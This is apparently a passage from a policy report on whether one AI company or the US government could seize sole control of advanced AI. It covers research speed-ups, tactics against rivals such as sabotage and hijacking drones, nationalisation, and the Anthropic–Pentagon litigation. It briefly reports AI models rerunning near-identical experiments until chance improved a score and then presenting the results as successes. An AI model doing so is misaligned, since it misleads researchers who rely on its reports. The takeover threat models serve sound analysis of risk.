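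OpenAI's figures seem at first to show a much sharper acceleration. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published how well the company's models predict text after their initial training alone, using a measure called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate." The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the fourth. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities across every word or word fragment in a text, so a lower score means better prediction.

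*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for 13 OpenAI models, all measured on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Perplexity itself, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next piece of text, used to fall by about 2 per cent a year and now falls by about 14 per cent.

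This probably does not show that AI sped up research sevenfold. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw says that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and a large stock of unused computing power all at once. If gw is right, the steep curve mainly shows OpenAI catching up. The measure also misses progress from later stages of training. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they came out almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from those later stages. The unseen sample was small, and a change in how the models split text into pieces may have affected the scores. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*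 (2026) reports that two broader indexes of capability show no comparable break, and that METR has offered only a hypothesis about why.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon lists the warning levels for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both accounts could be true if progress is getting harder and AI keeps it at the old rate by doing work that would otherwise have needed many more people.

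AI did badly when researchers tested it on whole research projects. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye 2026), Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique, giving each model 3,000 hours of chip time. Epoch compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. After allowing for how much Sol's technique slowed training, Epoch found that it achieved at most 15 per cent of the human method's gain. Fable's technique produced no gain. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance gave them a better score, then wrote up the results as successes. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a study of two unpublished papers, AI agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the agents' research.

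These tests measure whether AI can replace researchers, whereas METR estimated how much it helps them. AI could double a company's pace even if people still had to choose the problems and catch false claims. Owen and Bye also say that progress has been exceptionally fast. Newer models did better on their task, though those models probably already had the answer.

Even excellent AI researchers would have to wait for experiments, which need scarce chips. If a project spends half its time on thinking and programming and half on waiting for experiments, making the first half four times as fast makes the whole project only 1.6 times as fast. Even an infinite speedup of that half would only double the project's pace. This is one reason to be cautious about surveys in which staff estimate their own productivity. METR (2026) cites estimates of about four times from Anthropic and two times from its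 own research, and says both need a great deal of caution. Better AI could avoid some of the waiting by choosing experiments more wisely and learning more from small ones. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, took METR's assessment very seriously. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that it implies that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this by November below 4 per cent. All of them now think that, unless developers deliberately slow down, AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones. Before the update,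 the member who expected this soonest gave it even odds of happening before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They reached these dates by several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives the second half of 2027, and extending what staff say about their productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. The methods are less independent than they look, since several rely on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own data. If nostalgebraist's explanation is right, it removes much of the case for dates this early.

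The evidence supports a moderate speed-up at one company, perhaps twofold, and it is unclear how much of that AI caused. In the table, a twofold speed-up makes a three-month lead worth about three times the effective compute instead of about two, which is far too little to overpower a country. The sixfold pace in the last column would need much more automation than anyone has shown, though some forecasters expect that automation within a year or so.

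### Whether the market has room for several companies

A leader might also end up alone because rising costs push its competitors out, as Forethought expects. Epoch AI finds that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023. Suppose the industry earns $200 billion a year after the cost of running its models, and staying at the frontier costs each company $50 billion a year. Then there is room for four companies. If the cost of staying at the frontier doubles and earnings stay the same, there is room for two.

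Economists call a market a *natural monopoly* when one supplier can serve all of it more cheaply than several could. Water pipes are the usual example, because a second network under the same streets would be a waste. AI looks partly like this, because a company pays the huge expense of training a model once, however many customers it serves. Two companies that train similar models therefore duplicate most of the cost.

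Other features of the market favour several suppliers. Customers can easily switch between models, and many large customers would rather not depend on a single company. Chips are also scarce, and Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A leader that can't serve everyone leaves customers for the second- and third-best companies. Earnings have risen with costs, and investors have been willing to fund losses. The same three American companies have stayed at the top while costs multiplied, so with capability gaps at their current size, the market is probably not a natural monopoly.

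A large capability gap could change that. If the leader's AI earned twice as much per chip as a rival's, the leader could afford to pay up to twice as much for each chip, and the scarcity that had kept the rival in business would begin to push it out. The leader might also stop caring about customers if its AI were speeding up its own research, because its chief might value using chips for that research more than using them to serve the public.

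### How a leader could hold competitors back

Buying up chips is the simplest way to widen a lead, and it's legal in most circumstances. Only a few companies make advanced chips and the memory they need, and new factories take years to build. In October 2025 OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix that aimed for 900,000 wafers of memory chips a month, a large part of the world's supply. OpenAI had plenty of use for the memory, but competitors would have lost access to it whatever OpenAI's motive. However, long contracts protect rivals that already have chips, and Google designs its own. Anthropic rents chips from Google, so if Anthropic took the lead, one of its main competitors would also be one of its main suppliers.

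A leader can instead hire away a rival's staff. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the founders of Inflection, a start-up with its own advanced models, along with most of its staff. Inflection survived but stopped competing at the frontier. The hiring neutralised a rival within a few weeks by ordinary commercial means.

A leader can weaken rivals that use its models by cutting off their access. In June 2025, when press reports said OpenAI was about to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to Claude. The decision needed no sinister motive, since few companies want to supply a competitor. But a would-be sole ruler at the head of an AI company could just as easily cut off a government agency or a smaller holder that had built its work on the company's model, and could choose when to do it.

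Lobbying lets a leader use the state against its competitors. When Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency for powerful AI to the US Senate in May 2023, critics objected that licences would protect OpenAI from newcomers. Rules with a fixed cost, such as mandatory audits, burden small companies more than large ones. A ban on open-weight models would remove a class of competitors. Such rules may be worth having for safety, so someone with another motive can credibly argue for them on safety grounds.

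Even a rule that treats everyone equally could help a leader who cheats. Kaplan describes OpenAI's proposal that companies agree on common limits, based partly on log-perplexity, and not cross them until they are better at understanding and monitoring their AI. If every company obeyed, those behind would catch up with the leader at the limit, but a leader that secretly continued would extend its lead every month the others waited. Log-perplexity also doesn't measure gains from later stages of training, so a company could obey a limit based only on log-perplexity and still pull ahead.

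Sabotage would be a much bigger step. A leader with superior cyber capabilities might break into competitors' systems to steal their research, delay it or quietly spoil the results. Researchers expect many experiments to fail, so a victim could spend weeks looking for a mistake of its own. But sabotage is a serious crime, and discovery could unite the victims and the government against the leader. It makes most sense for a leader who expects to win before anyone investigates. Theft can also shorten a lead. Lifland and colleagues think China will probably be able to steal the training recipe for the first AI that outdoes human researchers, and a domestic rival with good spies might be able to do the same.

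### From better software to physical force

A company with the best AI in the world would still not have an army. Forethought thinks that by 2030, if AI were as efficient as the human brain, a leading company could afford to run between one and ten billion copies of a system as capable as a human worker. These copies could do far more weapons research than the whole world does today. But the company would still have to build and test prototypes, and its factories would need machine tools, metals, explosives and electricity. Workers, suppliers and officials could see much of this activity. AI could shorten each step, and robots could eventually do the building, but a company that gained its lead over a few months would still need more time to produce much military hardware.

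Rivals may not need to match the leader. A company three months behind will have today's best systems in three months, and for some kinds of defence that could be enough. If its AI can find and repair the flaws in an army's software, it may not matter that the leader's AI is better, because there will be fewer flaws left to find. For other tasks, such as predicting an opponent's next move or winning a battle between drones, only relative strength counts. The danger of a short lead depends heavily on which kind of task would decide the struggle, and nobody knows which kind that would be.

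A leader who hijacked existing weapons would not have to wait for factories to build new ones. Forethought describes a leader using AI to take control of robots and drones that the armed forces have already deployed. Few weapons could be hijacked this way while soldiers still operate most of them, but more could be as armies automate, especially if an army buys all its software from the leading company.

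A president would have less need for any of this, because presidents already command an army. They lack the AI, but the law gives them several ways to get it. A reader who commented on Cotra's essay thought the government partly or fully nationalising the AI companies was much more likely than one of those companies overpowering the state.

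## The case that the state would absorb its rivals

American law gives a president several ways to get AI from a company, while companies have no legal way to get an army. Some people therefore expect the state to take control of the companies before any contest between rival holders begins, so that whoever heads the state will command their AI.

### Why a government might not tolerate an independent AI company

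Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, made this argument in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, published just after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in February 2026. He thinks international law is fake, because nobody can enforce it against a strong state. His example is that the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson takes the comparison literally. If AI matters that much, a company that insists on deciding how the government may use it is building "a power base that potentially rivals the U.S. military". In that case, he argues, the government will make the company subordinate, remove its chief or destroy it. Thompson is predicting what people with guns will put up with, and he doesn't want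 Anthropic destroyed. He also says today's models are obviously not that powerful.

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* that a government needs a monopoly on force, because it can't make laws or protect anyone if a private militia could defeat it. Americans may own guns, but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working guns. Having several AI companies doesn't reassure him. If Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk each had a superintelligence, he writes, they would be warlords, and the elected government would be one more organisation under them. Smith thinks the companies must either submit to the state or try to overthrow it.

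With other weapons, the American government has taken a third option: private companies build the tanks, bombers and nuclear submarines, and the government controls who may buy and use them. But a tank maker would need soldiers to use its tanks in a coup, and it couldn't recruit an army without anyone noticing. An AI company with enough robots might not need recruits. So a government has reason to want more control over AI companies than it has over arms makers, though not necessarily to own them.

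A government that expects a confrontation also has a reason to start it early. Suppose officials think they would beat an AI company 95 per cent of the time today, but only 60 per cent of the time in two years, when its AI will be stronger. Let *K* be the harm to the government from a confrontation, such as lawsuits and lost investment, and *L* the further harm from losing one. Acting now does *K* + 0.05*L* of harm on average. If *r* is the chance that a confrontation will eventually be necessary, waiting does *r*(*K* + 0.4*L*). When *r* is 0.5, acting now is less harmful if *K* is less than 30 per cent of *L*. When *r* is 0.1, waiting is always less harmful. A public quarrel with a company could therefore bring a takeover forward just by persuading officials that a confrontation is likely.

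A president could move first without planning a coup. Foreign spies, unreliable suppliers and dangerous capabilities are ordinary reasons for a government to take control of an AI company, and a president could act on them openly, with the support of officials and perhaps most voters. A company chief preparing to seize power would have to hide almost everything. The next president would inherit that control and might be the one to abuse it, so rivals could lose their independence years before anyone tries to rule alone.

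### People who want the state to take control

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for a government takeover of AI development. In "The Project", a chapter of his manifesto *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that US officials would start taking AI seriously as suddenly as they had Covid. By 2027 or 2028, the leading companies would "voluntarily" merge, their core researchers would move to a secure site, and the government would be in charge. He thought private companies could not keep Chinese spies out and might ignore serious safety problems as they raced one another. He also thought it quite plausible that, if private companies built superintelligence, individual chief executives would have the power to "literally coup the US government". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are still separate companies in December 2026, though Aschenbrenner's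 deadline has not passed.

Aschenbrenner answers the fear of a tyrannical government by arguing that the country already lives with that danger. The American military could seize power today, and nobody proposes to guard against this by giving private companies their own nuclear arsenals. The country relies instead on courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders. This is a good argument about nuclear weapons, because a ruler who has them still needs people to collect taxes and patrol the streets, but it is much weaker for AI that could do the generals' work. Moving such AI from the companies to the government would remove the rival holders without restoring anyone's ability to refuse illegal orders.

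Other supporters give spying as their main reason. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. It also cites the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI.

By 2026, public control of AI had support across the political spectrum. Adam Thierer, who opposes it in every form, describes the proposals in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to own half of each large AI company. News reports said that senior Trump administration officials had held early talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or a portion of their profits.

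The journalist Spencer Ackerman would go further and seize the AI companies without paying their owners. In a late October column, republished in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and its ownership "a sovereignty question". He worries that the companies are embedding themselves in the security state. But seizing them would put their models under whoever runs the executive branch and its security agencies, unless Congress created a separate body to hold them.

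Even Sanders's half share could bring the leading AI companies under the government's control. If the shares carried ordinary votes, the government could block almost any decision at each company, and with a few allied shareholders it could replace the chief executives. If the shares carried no votes, the public would still get part of the money, but the president would gain much less power.

### Whether government involvement has to mean one project

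Thierer separates "hard" nationalisation, where the government owns a company outright, from "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. He objects that both replace competition with political decisions, because officials would have to choose which companies to support and which technical ideas to pursue. He expects innovation to suffer. He also thinks government control of communications technology has threatened free speech, and he would rather use broad taxes and general regulation. These are reasons not to absorb AI companies, but a frightened government might accept slower innovation to gain control.

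In the Forethought note on merging the Western projects, Hadshar and Davidson argue that a merger is plausible but not inevitable. They accept that Washington will very likely want to be heavily involved in AI for national security reasons, but say it could do so through defence contracts and public-private partnerships with several companies. They also point out that antitrust law works against a monopoly, and that rising costs are a reason to expect fewer projects, but not necessarily only one.

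Aschenbrenner's forecast is closer to this than it first appears, because he didn't expect literal nationalisation. He thought the companies' relationship with the Pentagon might look like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's, perhaps through a joint venture. Both sides expect something like defence contracting but disagree about whether the companies would stay separate. The danger of one-person rule depends at least as much on whether the companies could still refuse the government's demands.

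Madison argued that each branch of government should depend as little as possible on the others for its pay. Three AI contractors that depend on the government for their revenue would all fail that test. A president might find it harder to command a single company with strict regulators and mostly private customers than to command all three contractors.

### What American law allows

The government already has several legal powers over AI companies. A president who wanted to rule alone could use all of them, though none was written for that purpose.

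| Power | What the government can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Put its orders ahead of other customers' orders, allocate scarce materials and services, demand information | The Act's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953 |
| Procurement exclusion | Keep a company's products out of sensitive government systems, including products that come through contractors | Doesn't cover contractors' unrelated private business |
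| Secrecy rules | Classify work done for the government, withdraw security clearances, keep some patent applications secret | Ordinary classification doesn't cover what a company develops on its own |
| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners can receive chips, software or technology | Don't give the government the company's models |
| Emergency powers | Freeze assets in which foreigners have an interest, take over some communications networks in war or under threat of war | Congress wrote them for other purposes, and courts can reject a stretched reading |

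People who want the government to take over AI companies often mention the Defense Production Act. In 2023 President Biden used the Act's information-gathering powers to make developers report on their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It is less clear that a president could use the Act to demand a model without its maker's restrictions. Under Commerce Department rules, a company may refuse a priority order if it doesn't supply the item or if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. An AI company could say that it doesn't sell an unrestricted model. The government could reply that it was ordering the same model under a different contract, and no court has settled the question.

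The Act alone could not authorise the government to take private property without payment, because the Constitution requires compensation. A separate 1948 law lets a president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain compulsory military orders. That law covers "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, so it would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model.

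In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, without relying on a statute. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three within eight weeks, and he gave the mills back. The case is good evidence that American law can stop a president from absorbing an industry, at least when the president obeys the Court.

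A president who wants to weaken a company quickly may find export controls more useful than seizure, as the June order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 suggests. Congress has also exempted most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual law for challenging an agency's decision as arbitrary, but a company can still bring constitutional claims.

Secrecy could also weaken rivals by making it harder for them to expose a plot, because employees who reveal classified information risk prison. The more secret work a company does, the more of its best-informed people have to stay silent. Emergency powers are also easy to invoke, since a president can declare a national emergency alone, and the president can veto a resolution to end it.

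### China's campaign against its technology companies

China's government has shown how a state can subdue powerful companies while leaving them in private hands. On 24 October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later the authorities stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, two days before shares worth more than $34 billion were due to start trading. Ma largely disappeared from public view for about three months. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market position. That July they ordered app stores to remove the app of Didi, a ride-hailing company, days after it listed in New York. The government also banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects that month.

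Some of the complaints had merit. Ant arranged a huge amount of lending while carrying little of the risk, and Alibaba had pressed merchants not to sell on rival platforms. But company chiefs also learned from the campaign what could happen if they challenged the state. The other companies didn't unite to defend Ma. Tencent and Alibaba each promised large sums for the government's "common prosperity" programme in 2021, and Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023.

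These companies had money, data and hundreds of millions of users, but no armed force and no independent court to protect them. Frontier AI might give their successors more bargaining power, but they would still depend on the state for electricity and permission to operate. The party would also probably notice a challenge much sooner than it did in 2020.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

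The United States government has had one recent confrontation with a leading AI company. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives a mostly undisputed chronology of it.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms for defence work barred the mass surveillance of Americans and what the company calls lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without a person deciding. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these terms.

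In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons alone, and that existing law didn't anticipate what AI could do with surveillance. In his statement, as Thompson quotes it in Stratechery, he said that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble these into a picture of anyone's life.

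Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors if it refused. He also said he might declare Anthropic essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the limits. Judge Lin later observed that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as indispensable.

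Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company didn't help with the transition. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic rents its computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which have Pentagon contracts, so a complete ban could have neutralised the company without the government seizing anything.

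OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*, reports that OpenAI accepted use for "any lawful purpose", but that Altman said the agreement contained the same two limits Anthropic had wanted. It wasn't clear how both could be true. The contract may only have referred to existing law and military policy. OpenAI also said it would keep control of its safety systems, run the models through the cloud and involve its own security-cleared staff. Altman asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

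Federal agencies obeyed Trump quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury removed it within a week. But parts of the government kept dealing with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, the Pentagon's Emil Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Several agencies, including the National Security Agency, later sought or gained access to Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

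Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because Hegseth had used two procurement laws that are challenged in different courts. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, then filed a brief supporting their competitor. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) adds that nearly 900 employees of the two companies had signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse the uses Anthropic had barred. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over its Pentagon deal. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case file, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, also lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, civil liberties groups and technology trade associations.

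### Two courts, two answers

Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue lets the Pentagon exclude a source when an adversary might sabotage or subvert a sensitive military system. It doesn't let the Pentagon ban contractors from unrelated business with the company. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. It warned of hidden "backdoors", but Anthropic had no way to alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's AI. Lin wrote that national security "is not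 a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* predicted that the government would appeal.

In April the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, while it considered Anthropic's challenge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the order, which traces Hegseth's decision to Anthropic's refusal. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against having a court manage the military's AI supply during an armed conflict. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's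 decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the reasoning. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The majority thought that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions about AI regulation, and that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.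 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down unexpectedly and causing military operations to fail.

Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). The law's history concerned hostile states, whereas Anthropic was a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

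The two courts disagreed about the government's motive, but their technical findings can both be true. A company may have no way to reach an installed model, as Judge Lin found, while its training still makes the model refuse some requests, which worried Judge Katsas. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and Judge Lin saw no evidence of malice. But a commander needs to know before an operation which requests a model will refuse.

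On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems, but Judge Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans.

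### What each side can claim

The government had serious reasons to want a more dependable supplier. For a time, only Anthropic's frontier models had run on classified systems. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders suggested the Pentagon could call them for permission if it ever needed an exception to one of the limits. Thompson quotes a Semafor report that the contractor Palantir was alarmed by an Anthropic official's questions about the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and told the Pentagon. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in the operation at issue in the lawsuit. Still, a general could reasonably worry about needing a private company's approval during a war.

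Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, defends the designation on these grounds. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agrees with Judge Lin that the government can't end judicial review by invoking "national security", but says she gave too little weight to the uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Even Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI who called Hegseth's actions "attempted corporate murder", thought the military probably shouldn't accept such policy limits from a private company. He thought the Pentagon should only have cancelled the contract.

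The hopeful view of rivals depends on the same possibility that worried the Pentagon, that an AI or its supplier might refuse an order. A general wants AI that never fails to carry out a legitimate order, while someone guarding against a coup wants AI, and AI companies, that will refuse an illegitimate one. A promise to allow "all lawful uses" leaves room for both in principle, but the executive branch's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide what was lawful, and a would-be sole ruler could appoint them. According to Constantin, a presidential memo in June later barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces rely on unless the government approves first. This protects soldiers from losing a tool in battle, but it would also make it illegal for a company to switch off a model that a president was using to seize power.

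People who expect the state to win can point out that Anthropic's refusal didn't deprive the military of AI. A competitor filled the gap the same day, and by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers. The same thing happened after 2018, when Google decided, partly because of staff protests, not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone surveillance. Nolan notes that Amazon and Microsoft took over. If a president can buy a comparable model elsewhere, one company's refusal is mostly symbolic. To deny him the technology, every capable supplier would have to refuse, and competition gives each of them a reason not to.

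People who expect rivals to check the state can point out that Anthropic survived, kept its models and remained one of the three leaders. The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, and a court blocked the ban on contractors, the measure most likely to have crippled the company. Over a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, but it still had private customers to rely on. OpenAI took the contract but said it had kept the two limits. Employees of OpenAI and Google were willing to help Anthropic against the government, even though their employers were competitors that could gain from its exclusion.

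The government was not trying to seize power in this dispute. It wanted different contract terms, it had other suppliers, and it could lose in court without losing office. It had little reason to use its strongest powers, so the fact that it didn't use them is weak evidence of what a president would do while trying to seize power. Anthropic's best protection was a court order that officials were prepared to obey. Judge Lin issued it 27 days after the ban and took another five months to reach her main ruling. Six months is fast for a lawsuit, but it is longer than the lead that now separates the top AI companies.

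## What each holder could resist with

Sudden coups usually succeed or fail within days, long before any court could finish a case like Anthropic's, so an organisation that wants to stop one has to use what it already controls. People who expect rivals to check one another assume that capable AI would be useful at that moment. Those who expect the state to win answer that soldiers can take over the buildings where the AI runs.

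### Companies

An AI company can resist most quickly by switching off its service, but this works only if the model is *hosted* on servers the company owns or rents. Every request passes through those servers, so the company can close an account in minutes. An *installed* model, such as Claude at the Pentagon, runs on the customer's own machines, so the company can stop sending updates but can't shut it down.

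Microsoft switched off some of the cloud and AI services used by Unit 8200, Israel's electronic spying service, seven weeks after the *Guardian* reported in August 2025 that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. By then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere. Microsoft also had little to fear from Israel, because its headquarters and most of its servers are outside the country. An American company that cut off the president would have its executives, staff and most of its computing power within reach of federal agents.

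Forethought puts some hope in terms of service enforced by limits built into the system itself, because one side can't remove them alone. That is true of a hosted model, but engineers who have an installed copy can retrain it to stop refusing, at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. A careful plotter would do this beforehand. Otherwise, retraining and testing would take time, and a model that refused to help for the first week might do more good than a lawsuit that took six months to succeed.

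Companies can also publicly contradict a plotter who claims to have won. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, and Google and Microsoft run much of the country's email. Competitors have recently shown that they can make public statements together. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). On 2 December eight companies, including Google, Apple and Amazon, backed new government advice on encryption in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). But the letter was about hackers and the statement supported the government, so both are weak evidence of whether the same companies would publicly contradict a president.

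AI companies' skill at defending networks may be more useful. In 2020 Russian spies hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds software, which organisations use to manage their networks. About 18,000 customers installed the update, including several federal departments. A private security company, FireEye, discovered the code about nine months after it began to spread, because the spies had broken into FireEye too. AI companies could look for a plotter's code much faster, but the armed forces would first have to let them examine military systems.

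### How the companies handled a code-breaking discovery

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes two attacks its researchers found using its Mythos Preview model. One exploits a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other is a new attack on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic and OpenAI were much less open about the weaknesses they later found in cryptography that does protect the internet.

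VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) about much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They thought they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. VandeHei found it unclear whether they all did, but Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, says all three had. According to its sources, Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had almost stopped in November.

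The companies also let the government influence what the public would learn. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and they withheld their methods. Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking. But the companies also mildly disagreed in public with the pause, which they were apparently observing. Their joint statement endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

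The NSA is considering several further restrictions. People in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and the agency might get the first look at any important finding. It is unclear whether these rules would be binding or who would enforce them. If they were binding, officials would decide which of a company's employees could do the work, and could later reverse those decisions. The NSA would also know about some weaknesses before anyone else could repair them. A would-be sole ruler with that knowledge might read a rival's messages, or forge the digital signatures that computers use to check that an update or an order is genuine.

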